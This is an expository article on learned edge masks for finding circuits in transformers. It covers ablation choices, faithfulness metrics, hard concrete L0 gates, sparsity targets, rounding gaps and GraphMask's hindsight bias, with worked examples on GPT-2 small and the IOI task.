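# Learned masks over the edges of a model's computation graph

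## Edges, masks and circuits in a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies a network's internals to work out how it computes its answers. Much of this research concerns circuits, which are small parts of a trained network that still produce some chosen behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name, after researchers disable everything else. Finding the first circuits in language models took long manual work. Learned edge masks automate the search. A researcher puts an adjustable gate on every connection between the network's components, then uses gradient descent, the same procedure that trained the network, to close as many gates as possible while keeping the output close to the original. The connections whose gates stay open are the proposed circuit. How much such a circuit explains depends heavily on what counts as a connection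 and what it means to remove one.

### The residual stream and its edges

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The network first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers study most often, this vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts.

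The first part of the layer is a set of attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between tokens. At each position, a head computes a query from that position's vector, and a key and a value from the vector at that position and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key to get a set of weights, uses them to take a weighted average of the values, and applies a linear projection to produce its output. The second part is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, a small, ordinary neural network that processes each position separately.

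Each part adds its output to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus everything earlier components have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and point out that the heads in a layer are independent of each other. The usual description stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Multiplying each result by its own block of that matrix and adding the products gives the same output, so a single head can be treated as a unit.

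If hᵢ is the residual stream before component i, and fᵢ the function which that component computes, then

yᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ) and hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + yᵢ.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, expand this recurrence, with y₀ for the embedding:

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁).

The two forms describe the same computation, but the second shows that component i receives a separate contribution from every earlier component, however many layers lie between them. In the model's computation graph, the components are the nodes and these contributions are the edges. A 2026 survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, still draws the graph this way, with heads and MLP layers as nodes.

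Before a component reads the stream, layer normalisation rescales it by an amount that depends on the whole sum. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their account because most of it folds into the neighbouring weights, but a change to one term of the sum still slightly rescales the other terms.

### Counting the edges

A head uses the residual stream three times, for its queries, keys and values, and the useful sources may differ between the three. A common convention therefore gives each head three inputs with separate edges. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each of which adds 13 outputs to the stream, one from each of its 12 heads and one from its MLP block. The edge count below numbers the layers ℓ from 0 to 11.

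| Receiving end | Inputs per layer | Sources for each input | Edges in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 36 | 1 + 13ℓ | 31,320 |
| MLP blocks | 1 | 13 + 13ℓ | 1,014 |
| Final output | one for the whole model | 157 | 157 |

The MLP block has 12 more sources than the attention heads in the same layer because it runs after them and also receives their outputs. The model has 32,491 edges in total, which matches the figure in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

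Other published totals follow slightly different counting rules. Bhaskar and colleagues' results table lists 3,872,820 edges for CodeLlama-13B, a programming model with 40 layers of 40 heads, while the method above gives 3,877,661. The difference of 4,841 hardly matters for a model of this size, but it is exactly the number of edges that leave the embedding, so the table seems to omit them. The same paper's running text gives 3.88 million, which fits the count that includes them.

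The choice of nodes matters much more. Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that a model's graph is not unique, because a node could be a whole layer or a single multiplication. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, give every component a separate node at each token position, because an edge may help at one position and hurt at another. Each ordinary edge then recurs once per token, which makes about 487,000 edges for a 15-token prompt, not counting those that run between positions. When they ranked GPT-2 small's edges by importance for one task, letting such opposite effects cancel out changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, whereas repeating one ranking method on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%. The percentage of edges a circuit keeps therefore depends on how the graph is defined, and percentages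 from different graphs are not comparable.

### What it means to remove an edge

The standard example is the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which Li and Janson credit to a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues. One of its prompts is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the right next word is "John", which GPT-2 small predicts. To do this correctly, a model must identify which two names have appeared and which of them appeared twice.

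Suppose that some head carries the information that Mary is the repeated name, and that a researcher wants to know what happens without it. The later components still expect a vector from this head, so something has to take its place. Replacing a value in this way is ablation, and there are four standard kinds:

- Zero ablation puts a vector of zeros in its place.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many IOI prompts. The names vary from prompt to prompt, so the average favours none of them. It does preserve whatever the prompts have in common, for instance that a name should come next.
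- Resample ablation uses the head's output on another prompt drawn at random from the task, say "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave the ball to".
- Counterfactual ablation, also called interchange ablation, uses the head's output on a minimally changed version of the same prompt. Hanna and colleagues swap the repeated name for a third one: "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave the apple to". With no name repeated, Mary and John become about equally likely.

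Li and Janson distinguish two ways such a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes the information about this prompt, while what they call spoofing brings in other information. In the resample case, the later components receive a signal that Tom is the repeated name, although Tom isn't in the sentence. The model may then fail because of this contradiction, and a researcher would wrongly attribute the whole failure to the missing information. Zeros can have a similar effect, since the later components may never have received a zero vector from that head during training. Hanna and colleagues consider the mean a reasonable substitute for counterfactual values in practice, but Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite an argument that mean values, like zeros, take the network too far from any state it could really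 be in.

Counterfactual ablation mostly avoids such contradictions and has become the usual choice for circuits, but it removes less. In the example, the two prompts are identical before "Sally". Information in these models flows only forwards, so every component produces the same outputs at those positions in both runs, and swapping them changes nothing. A head that only records "Mary" and "John" when they first appear will therefore look dispensable. The resulting circuit will contain what the model needs to distinguish the original prompt from the altered one, but it may lack components that both prompts need equally. In the version that Li and Janson attribute to Wang and colleagues, the altered prompt has random, distinct names throughout, so the circuit must also carry the original names. Researchers who report "counterfactual ablation on IOI" may therefore have removed different information.

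These differences affect measured results. Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on IOI and ranked them by the damage. The ranking from zero ablation had a correlation of only 0.590 with the one from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.828 for resample ablation. Their own method, which finds the replacement value by training, came closest. Conmy and colleagues ran an automated edge search on IOI and scored its agreement with the circuit found by hand, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.869 with values from corrupted prompts and 0.539 with zeros. But on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, zeros recovered the true circuit perfectly and values from corrupted prompts did badly. No kind of ablation is best everywhere, so researchers should always state which kind they used to find a circuit.

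To apply ablation to edges, Hanna and colleagues give each edge from a node u to a later node v a number mᵤᵥ, equal to 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not. These numbers are the mask. With zᵤ for the output of u in the current run and z′ᵤ for its output on the altered prompt, the input to v becomes

Σ [ mᵤᵥ · zᵤ + (1 − mᵤᵥ) · z′ᵤ ], summed over all nodes u before v.

If every mask value is 1, this is the full model run on the original prompt, and if every value is 0, it is the full model run on the altered prompt. For other mask values, zᵤ generally differs from u's output in the intact model, because ablations upstream may have changed u's inputs. Edge masks can also pass a node's output along some edges and block it on others, which masks on whole nodes cannot do.

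### How far the circuit's output is from the model's

A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two such distributions. For the model's distribution P and the circuit's distribution Q it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) · ln( P(t) / Q(t) ), summed over all tokens t.

It is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise, and it weighs most heavily the tokens that the model itself considers likely.

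The logit difference compares only two tokens. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary" equals ln( P(John) / P(Mary) ). Here are invented figures for a model and three candidate circuits on the Mary and John prompt, with all other tokens grouped together.

| | John | Mary | Other | Logit difference | KL divergence from the model |
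|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Circuit A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Circuit B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 2.08 | 0.45 |
| Circuit C | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 3.78 | 0.08 |

For circuit A, the KL divergence is 0.80 · ln(0.80/0.60) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.30) + 0, or 0.12. Circuit B matches the model's logit difference exactly, but it has the highest KL divergence because it puts more than half of its probability on words other than the two names. Circuit C has the lowest KL divergence, but its logit difference is furthest from the model's because it gives John a larger lead over the other name than the model does.

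This overshooting happens in practice. Some heads in the hand-found IOI circuit push against the right answer, so a search that simply maximises the logit difference can improve its score by dropping them. In one such run, Conmy and colleagues saw the logit difference of the shrinking subgraph range from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the hand-found circuit. They recommend KL divergence as the least flawed measure they tried. It also needs no list of right and wrong answers, so it works for any next-token task.

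Both quantities need a reference point. If a model gives "John" a probability of 1 and a circuit gives each of the two names 0.5, the KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. Bhaskar and colleagues take this value as a sign that a circuit is choosing between the names at random. For metrics like the logit difference, Hanna and colleagues rescale the result so that 0 is the model's score on altered prompts and 1 is its score on the originals. If the model's logit difference on the altered prompts in the example is zero, circuit A recovers 0.69/2.08, or about a third, of the behaviour.

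### The search problem

With these pieces in place, Bhaskar and colleagues state circuit discovery as an optimisation problem. Let G be the set of all edges, C the set that the circuit keeps, x a prompt and x̃ its altered version:

minimise over C the average of D( p_G(y | x) ‖ p_C(y | x, x̃) ), subject to 1 − |C| / |G| ≥ c.

Here p_G and p_C are the output distributions of the model and the circuit, D is normally the KL divergence, and the average is over the task's prompts. The left-hand side of the constraint is the sparsity, the share of edges removed. Without the constraint, the best circuit would be the whole model. With c = 0.98, a circuit in GPT-2 small can keep at most 649 edges. Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits of about this size that keep 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% of the model's performance.

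There are too many circuits to try them all. Each of the 32,491 edges is either in or out, which gives 2³²⁴⁹¹ possible circuits, a number with 9,781 digits. Fixing the size at 325 edges, or 1% of the total, still leaves more than 10⁷⁸⁸. A machine that had tested a billion circuits every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10²⁷.

Scoring each edge once and keeping the best ones is not guaranteed to find the best circuit, because the edges depend on each other. An edge into a head is useless if the circuit contains no path from that head to the output, and two edges that carry the same information may each seem unnecessary while the other is present. Greedy search, which tests removals one at a time, and attribution patching, which estimates every edge's effect from gradients, are both used despite this problem. Mask training adjusts all the gates together, so each gate's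 value can respond to the state of the others. However, gradient descent cannot directly train gates that can only be 0 or 1, because such gates don't provide a slope to follow.

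## How an on-or-off choice becomes trainable

Letting gates take values between 0 and 1 makes it possible to train them with gradient descent, but a search for a small circuit must also reduce the number of nonzero gates. This count is the same whether a gate is at 0.9 or 0.1, and it falls only when the gate reaches 0. Its gradient is zero everywhere else, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly.

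Circuit researchers took their solution from pruning, the practice of removing parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, attach a gate to each weight or neuron and minimise

task loss + λ · (number of gates that are not zero),

where λ is the price of keeping one gate open. The count is the L0 norm of the gates. Their starting point is to make the gates random. If gate j is open with probability πⱼ and closed otherwise, the expected count is just the sum of the πⱼ, which has a slope of 1 in each of them. That takes care of the penalty. The task loss is harder, because it is now an average over all the on-or-off combinations, and training needs to know how this average changes with each πⱼ.

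### Four ways to get a gradient

An invented example with a single gate z shows how the available methods differ. The task loss is L(z) = 3 − 3z + 2z², which is 3 with the gate closed and 2 with it open. If the gate is open with probability π, the average loss is 3 − π. The true slope is therefore −1 for every π, so training should raise π to 1. In this example, π is currently 0.9.

Score-function estimation, also known as REINFORCE, draws the gate at random and multiplies the resulting loss by the derivative of the log-probability of that draw. Suppose the gate is open with probability π = 0.9, and the loss is 2 when it is open and 3 when it is closed. An open draw then gives a gradient estimate of 2/0.9, or about 2.2, and a closed draw gives −3/0.1, or −30. Over many draws these average to the true gradient, −1, but about nine steps in ten move π the wrong way, and the tenth offsets them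 with a much larger step. In a real network, thousands of gates share a single loss value, which makes the estimates noisier. Louizos and colleagues note that the usual remedies need an auxiliary model or several runs of the network per step.

Straight-through estimation also runs the network with a gate of 0 or 1, but it computes the gradient as if the hard step had a slope of 1. The gradient is therefore the slope of L at the drawn value, which is 1 for an open gate and −3 for a closed one. At π = 0.9 these average to 0.6, so training lowers π, which settles at 0.75 instead of 1. The error arises because closing an open gate slightly would lower this loss, and the method follows that slope even though the gate can only be fully open or fully closed. In practice the bias may be tolerable. Xia, Zhong and Chen (2022), in *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models*, found that a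 straight-through estimator performed comparably to the random gates described below, but they preferred the random gates because the sparsity was easier to control.

The simplest option has no randomness. The gate is the sigmoid of a trainable number, sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and the penalty is λ times the gate's value, known as an L1 penalty. The gradient is exact, but for a different problem that allows half-open gates. Without a penalty, the example's gate settles at 0.75, where the loss is 1.875, lower than at either 0 or 1. With λ = 1, it settles at 0.5. An L1 penalty shrinks every gate, including those on necessary edges, whereas an L0 penalty is the same for any non-zero value. A sigmoid also never quite reaches 0, so someone has to choose a threshold afterwards.

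Two groups introduced the concrete distribution, which is closely related to the Gumbel-softmax, in 2016. It keeps the randomness but separates it from the trainable number. A smooth formula takes a random number as an input and combines it with the gate's parameter, so the gradient can pass through the formula. A setting called the temperature controls how close the draws tend to be to 0 or 1. At a temperature of zero, they become true on-or-off choices, but the gradient is lost. At any usable temperature, the gate is never exactly 0. This matters for a circuit because an edge with a gate of 0.01 still lets through a trace of the original signal, which later components may be able to use.

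| Method | Gradient, judged against true 0-or-1 gates | Noise from the gates | Exact zeros in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function (REINFORCE) | unbiased | high | yes |
| Straight-through | biased | moderate | yes |
| Sigmoid with L1 penalty | biased, and shrinks useful gates | none | no |
| Concrete | biased, less so at low temperature | moderate | no |
| Hard concrete | biased, less so at low temperature | moderate | yes |

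### The hard concrete gate

The last row of the table is the proposal of Louizos and colleagues. They stretch the concrete distribution slightly beyond 0 and 1 and then clip off the overhanging ends. Each gate has one trainable number, written log α, and at each training step the gate's value comes from four operations:

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid( (ln u − ln(1 − u) + log α) / β ).
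3. Stretch it to the interval from −0.1 to 1.1: s̄ = 1.2 · s − 0.1.
4. Clip it: z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

In the second operation, ln u − ln(1 − u) turns the uniform noise into a real number that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Adding log α makes the gate more likely to be open if log α is positive and closed if it is negative. β is the temperature, which Louizos and colleagues set to 2/3. With log α = 0, a draw of u = 0.7 gives s = 0.781 and a gate of 0.837. A draw of u = 0.9 gives s = 0.964, which is stretched to 1.057 and then clipped to exactly 1. By symmetry, u = 0.1 gives a gate of exactly 0.

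The probability that a gate is not zero has a simple formula. The clipped value is above 0 when s̄ is, which requires s to exceed 0.1/1.2, or 1/12. Undoing the sigmoid turns this into

(ln u − ln(1 − u) + log α) / β > ln(1/11) = −2.398,

and with β = 2/3 the noise term must exceed −1.599 − log α. This kind of noise exceeds any number t with probability sigmoid(−t), so

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log α + 1.599).

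For a general stretch from γ to ζ, the probability that a gate is nonzero is sigmoid(log α − β · ln(−γ/ζ)). Summing this over all gates gives the expected L0, a smooth function of the trainable numbers that can be computed without sampling. By the same reasoning, the probability that a gate is exactly 1 is sigmoid(log α − 1.599). The table below lists both probabilities for five settings. Its last column shows the fixed gate value that Louizos and colleagues use after training, which is sigmoid(log α) after the same stretch and clip.

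| log α | Exactly 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Exactly 1 | Not zero | Fixed value after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.802 | 0.188 | 0.010 | 0.198 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.599 | 0.374 | 0.027 | 0.401 | 0.043 |
| 0 | 0.168 | 0.664 | 0.168 | 0.832 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.374 | 0.599 | 0.973 | 0.957 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.188 | 0.802 | 0.990 | 1 |

The penalty counts an evenly balanced gate, with log α = 0, as 0.832 of an open one, because it treats a gate value of 0.05 the same as a value of 1. The penalty's slope in log α is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the gate is non-zero. This slope is 0.25 for a gate with even odds of being zero and 0.01 for one at log α = 3, so the penalty pushes a firmly open gate about a twenty-fifth as strongly as an even-odds one. The task loss passes no gradient back to log α when a draw is clipped, which happens in 81% of draws at log α = 3 or −3. Louizos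 and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that the noise smooths the gate on average.

The noise also pushes gates towards 0 and 1, though it doesn't guarantee that they get there. In the invented example, if z is random with mean μ, the average of 3 − 3z + 2z² is L(μ) plus twice the variance of z. A gate whose value varies therefore has a higher average L than a fixed gate with the same mean, and the difference disappears only when the gate gives nearly the same value every time.

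In the original experiments, the method worked well on small image tasks. A wide residual network with these gates had a test error of 3.83% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compared with 3.89% for the same network with ordinary dropout. On handwritten digits, a network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons kept 219 inputs, 214 neurons in the first hidden layer and all 100 in the second, with an error of 1.4%. Most of the pruned units were inputs because the penalty counted weights, and each input gate controls 300 of them. A learned mask therefore depends on what the penalty counts, as well as on the task.

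### Aiming for a chosen size

A gate can multiply a whole component instead of a single weight. According to the survey *Model Compression and Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024), L0 methods for language models differ mainly in which units they prune. In 2019 Elena Voita and colleagues gated the attention heads of translation models, multiplying the output of each head i by a gate zᵢ and summing the results to get the layer's output. Xia and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that only a small subset of heads matters and most can be removed.

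A practical difficulty was λ. A price per gate does not fix how many gates will survive. Wang, Wohlwend and Lei (2019), in *Structured Pruning of Large Language Models*, saw the same λ lead to very different model sizes after slight changes in the learning rate or the pruning schedule. They replaced the fixed price with a term that drives the expected size s, which they compute from the expected L0, towards a target t:

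g = λ₁ · (s − t) + λ₂ · (s − t)².

Training updates the gates to lower the total loss and the two multipliers, λ₁ and λ₂, to raise it. Both multipliers start at zero. At each step λ₁ changes in proportion to s − t, so it grows while the model is too large and falls while it is too small. λ₂ changes in proportion to (s − t)², so it can only grow. Together they add λ₁ + 2λ₂(s − t) to the gradient of the loss with respect to the size s. The first term acts like λ, except that training sets it. The second pushes the size toward the target in proportion to the gap between them, and the push for a given gap gets stronger the longer the target goes unmet.

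Suppose, as an invented example, that s stays 0.30 above the target for ten steps and the multipliers have a learning rate of 1. Then λ₁ reaches 3, λ₂ reaches 0.9 and the force is 3.54. If the model then shrinks to 0.05 below the target, the force is still 2.91 and keeps closing gates. λ₁ falls by only 0.05 per step, so the sparsity can overshoot before it settles. Once s settles at t, the λ₂ term exerts no force, and λ₁ equals the rate at which the task loss would rise if the model shrank further. A researcher would otherwise have to find this value by trial and error.

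Wang and colleagues give the multipliers a separate learning rate and raise the target sparsity linearly over the early part of training, so that the model loses parameters gradually. The units they remove are rank-one pieces of each weight matrix. On a word-level language model with 100 million parameters, removing half of the parameters raised the perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 24.5 to 25.3. A version that removed pieces by size instead of training L0 gates reached 25.6. At 80% removal, the simpler version was slightly ahead, at 31.3 against 31.9, so the better control that the Lagrangian term offers doesn't always produce a better model.

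The approach spread quickly. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) also replaces the L0 penalty with constraints, and can set a separate one for each layer, such as 48 at once on the image network ResNet-50. According to the paper, tuning a penalty to meet even one of these constraints could take too much computation to attempt. *DRPruning* (2024) describes how Sheared LLaMA, a method for shrinking large language models, uses hard concrete masks on layers, heads and hidden dimensions with the same linear and quadratic terms. Sheared LLaMA then keeps the highest-scoring parts at the end.

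### Coarse and fine masks together

Closing every head in a layer removes the layer's attention, but Xia and colleagues observed that masks on single heads rarely do this in practice. One possible reason is that independent gates are seldom all closed at once. If twelve independent hard concrete gates each have log α = −3, each is zero in 80% of draws, but all twelve are zero together in only about 7%. The network therefore seldom runs without the layer's attention during training.

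Their method, CoFi (for coarse- and fine-grained pruning), adds a gate for each attention layer and each MLP block and multiplies it by the finer gates inside:

attention output = z_layer · Σ z_head,i · (output of head i).

The MLP block has a similar product, with one gate for the block and one for each intermediate neuron. Another set of gates, shared by all layers, applies to the dimensions of the residual stream. A weight survives only if every gate that applies to it is open, so the expected sparsity is a sum of products of gates, and closing a block's gate removes all the weights in that block. CoFi uses hard concrete gates and the Lagrangian term of Wang and colleagues.

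Xia and colleagues tested CoFi on BERT, a 2018 language model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. At 95% sparsity, the pruned model ran about 12 times as fast as the full model and scored 80.6% on a sentence-inference test, compared with 84.8% before pruning. Without the layer gates, models of the same size scored the same on this test but ran only 8.4 times as fast as the full model. On a question-answering test, leaving out both the layer gates and the residual-stream gates lowered the score from 82.6 to 74.1. At 60% sparsity, leaving out these gates made little difference. Coarse gates help mainly when very little of the network will remain, as in circuit discovery. Bhaskar and colleagues applied hard concrete gates and the Lagrangian term to edges in 2024.

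These successes are limited evidence for circuit discovery because Wang, Xia and their colleagues keep training the weights while the gates close, so the remaining parts can learn to do the work of the removed ones. The result is a good small network, but its parts need not be the ones that did the job originally. Circuit searches therefore keep the weights frozen. Pruning can also work with frozen weights. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains only the masks, and removing 20% of the attention heads and MLP channels from LLaMA-7B lowered average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 65.96% to 64.13%. That is far milder than removing 98% of the edges, and these masks can also rescale the remaining parts, which a circuit mask is not allowed to do.

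### Gale and colleagues' tests at scale

The early results on small image tasks did not carry over smoothly to larger ones. In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) ran more than 4,000 experiments with L0 gates and competing pruning methods on two models that were large for the time, an English-to-German translation transformer and ResNet-50. They gated individual weights and trained the weights and gates together.

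The L0 gates worked on the transformer. They and another trained method, variational dropout, gave the best models at low to moderate sparsity. At high sparsity, simply deleting the smallest weights gave better models, and it trained 1.24 times faster than the L0 gates. The L0 gates failed on ResNet-50. Across hundreds of runs, the network either kept its full accuracy and lost no weights, or became sparse and did no better than guessing. Gale and colleagues tried four starting values for the gates, 20 penalty strengths for each, and four combinations of other regularisers. They also tried doubling the training time and changing the temperature, without success. In each run, training went normally until the L0 term began to fall, and then accuracy collapsed.

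These findings don't settle whether the method works on edges. Gale and colleagues say that other settings might have succeeded, and their runs used a penalty instead of a target size. Learning a mask over 32,491 edges with frozen weights is also a much smaller problem than learning one over millions of weights while they train. But the all-or-nothing pattern is still relevant, because the sources of trouble described below are not specific to ResNet-50.

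### Why mask training is unstable

Training the gates is difficult partly because the gradient is noisy. Louizos and colleagues draw a single set of gates for each batch of examples, which saves time but, as they acknowledge, makes the gradient more variable. Each training step is then based on the loss of one random subnetwork, so a useful gate may appear harmful because other gates happened to be closed.

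Huang and colleagues compared ordinary hard concrete gates with a deterministic version that removes the randomness. On LLaMA-7B at 20% sparsity, average accuracy was 59.95% with the ordinary gates and 61.74% with the deterministic ones. On DeepSeekMoE-16B, a model that routes each token to a few of its many subnetworks, the difference was only 0.07 points. The deterministic version also included an extra term that pushes gates towards 0 and 1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the randomness. Letting gates exceed 1 produced a larger gain on LLaMA-7B, of 2.18 points. Gates above 1 are legitimate when the aim is a fast model, but in a circuit they would amplify an edge beyond its normal strength and so change the computation under study.

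The penalty must also be balanced against the task loss. If the penalty is too weak, the gates stay open, and if it is too strong, they close before the task loss has identified the useful ones. A fixed λ can be too weak at one point in a run and too strong at another. *Structured Pruning of Neural Networks with Budget-Aware Regularization* (Lemaire, Achkar and Jodoin, 2018) uses a penalty that rises to infinity as the network's size V approaches a budget b. In its simplest form the multiplier is V²/(b − V) for b = 1, which is 0.5 at half the budget, 8.1 at nine-tenths and 98 at 99%. Lowering the budget at a constant rate made the gradients spike near the end of training. An S-shaped schedule worked better. It lowers the budget slowly at first, while the value of each part is still unknown, and slowly again at the end, when the remaining choices are hardest. The linear ramp of Wang and colleagues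 is a gentler version of the same precaution.

Some gates also settle at a value between 0 and 1. This can happen even when the best on-or-off choice is obvious, as with the invented loss above, whose lowest point is at 0.75. The average of many draws from a hard concrete gate can also settle between 0 and 1. To push gates toward 0 or 1, Huang and colleagues add a term proportional to s(1 − s) for each gate's score s, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. As training proceeds, they also sharpen the curve that turns the trainable number into a score, until it approaches a step. Such explicit pressure isn't always needed. Wang and colleagues plotted their gates' parameters every few thousand steps and saw them separate, after some initial exploration, into one group that was almost certainly open and another that was almost certainly closed.

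### The rounding gap

When training ends, each gate must be set to a fixed number, which for a circuit must be 0 or 1. The final network can behave differently from the networks that training optimised. This difference is the rounding gap, and the hard concrete formulas show how large it can be.

The fixed value in the last column of the earlier table is zero only when log α is below −2.40. At that point the gate is still non-zero in 31% of training draws. If every gate in a network has log α = −2, about 60% of the gates are closed in the sampled networks, and the expected L0 matches this sparsity, but after training every gate takes the value 0.043. If log α then falls to −2.5 for every gate, the expected share of open gates drops only from 40% to 29%, but the final network goes from having every gate slightly open to having every gate closed.

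Gale and colleagues ran into the first half of this when they applied weight-level gates to a wide residual network. The network had about the sparsity that Louizos and colleagues had reported during training, but none afterwards. The sharp change between −2 and −2.5 might also have contributed to the all-or-nothing results on ResNet-50. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gale and colleagues tried a modified rule for the final gates without success.

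Other rules for fixing the gates avoid the cliff but have other weaknesses. Wang and colleagues rank the gates by their expected values and keep as many of the highest as the target size allows. This guarantees the sparsity but not the loss, and the cut-off is close to arbitrary among gates with nearly equal scores. Xia and colleagues set a threshold from the expected sparsity of each weight matrix. Lemaire and colleagues compute the budget from the rounded network throughout training, so at least the size doesn't change when training ends.

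In pruning, further training can repair a moderate rounding gap. Xia et al. and Lemaire et al. both fine-tune the weights after fixing the gates. In circuit discovery the weights must stay as they are, so any damage from rounding remains in the circuit. A mask may reproduce the model almost perfectly while its gates are soft, then do much worse once they are rounded to fully on or off. A faithfulness score therefore describes the circuit only if researchers compute it after rounding.

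## The first masks used to explain models, 2020 to 2023

A mask meant to explain a model has to keep the parts that the original network used, whereas pruning only has to produce a smaller network that works, whatever its remaining parts did before. The researchers who first used pruning gates for explanation therefore froze the network's weights. They soon found that even with frozen weights, a mask could reproduce the network's answers while leaving out most of what the network had relied on.

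### GraphMask

The clearest early demonstration was on graph neural networks, which take a graph as input, such as the words of a sentence joined by their grammatical relations. In each layer, the network computes a message along every edge, and each node combines its incoming messages into a new vector. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) presented GraphMask, a method that puts a gate on every message in every layer. These edges belong to the input graph, not to a graph of the model's components, so the masks show which relations in the data the network used in each layer, but not which heads or neurons were involved.

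A closed gate replaces the message m with a trained vector b, called the baseline:

new message = z · m + (1 − z) · b.

This is the same mixture as in counterfactual ablation, except that a trained constant replaces the value from an altered prompt. Deleting messages can make a network unstable if it was trained on nodes with many neighbours and a node is left with few. Using a baseline keeps the number of messages the same, but the replacements carry no information about their individual edges. Li and Janson apply the same principle when they train replacement values for transformer components.

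For each layer, a small neural network takes the vectors of the two nodes and the message between them and outputs the log α of a hard concrete gate, so the gates are not free parameters. The network is trained on many examples and then predicts gates for new ones. It uses only what is available to the original model at that point in the computation, which excludes later layers and the final answer.

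Training looks for the fewest open gates that keep the output within a tolerance β of the original output. With D for the divergence between the two outputs, the quantity to optimise is

expected number of open gates + λ · (D − β).

Training sets λ the same way as Wang and colleagues' multipliers, so the penalty on errors grows whenever the output drifts too far. Their method minimised the loss for a network of fixed size. GraphMask instead looks for the smallest network that keeps the loss within a set tolerance, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how many edges a behaviour needs. A tolerance of 0.03 worked well on all the tasks. Because one λ covers the whole dataset, the tolerance holds on average, and single examples may exceed it.

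Schlichtkrull and colleagues also had to take some of the precautions used in pruning. They started with all gates open, a step they call essential, and added gates to the top layer before working downwards. The gates ended up close to 0 or 1, so rounding them probably changed little.

### Hindsight bias

Checking whether a mask keeps the right edges requires a network whose workings are known, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained one on a counting task. Each input is a star-shaped graph with 6 to 12 coloured edges that all lead to a central node, and the network must determine whether one given colour is more common than another. The trained network answers every example correctly, so it must count all the edges of both colours and can ignore the rest. A faithful mask should therefore keep all the edges of those two colours.

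Suppose a graph has four black edges, three blue ones and three of other colours, and a network must decide whether black outnumbers blue. It has to count seven edges to find out. But once the answer is known to be "yes", a single black edge is enough to reproduce it, because one is more than zero. When the answer is "no", the network gives the same answer with no edges. A mask fitted to one example can therefore drop edges that the network needed to find the answer, an error that Schlichtkrull and colleagues call hindsight bias.

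They compared six ways of choosing edges. Precision is the share of kept edges that the network needs, recall is the share of needed edges that the method keeps, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search for the smallest sufficient subset | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, gates fitted to each example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
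| Information bottleneck (adds noise to messages) | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, shared gate predictor | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

*GNNExplainer* (2019), by Ying and colleagues, was the closest earlier method. It trains a soft mask over the edges separately for each example, and because its gates need not reach exactly 0, even low-scoring edges may influence the output. On this task it found almost the same tiny subsets as the exhaustive search. That search is exact, so its low recall comes from looking for the smallest sufficient subset of edges for a single example, not from poor optimisation. GraphMask's per-example gates did slightly better, perhaps only because gradient descent did not always reach the smallest subset.

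The shared predictor avoids the problem because it lacks the information to determine which shortcut would be safe. In this network, two edges of the same colour carry identical messages, so they get the same gate probability, and the predictor can't keep one black edge while dropping the others. It also can't drop all the blue edges, because that would turn many correct "no" answers into "yes". The sparsest rule that works across examples is to keep both colours and drop the rest. This task also favours GraphMask, because the correct answer is a simple rule about edge types that a small predictor can easily learn. Real networks may not use their edges in such a regular way.

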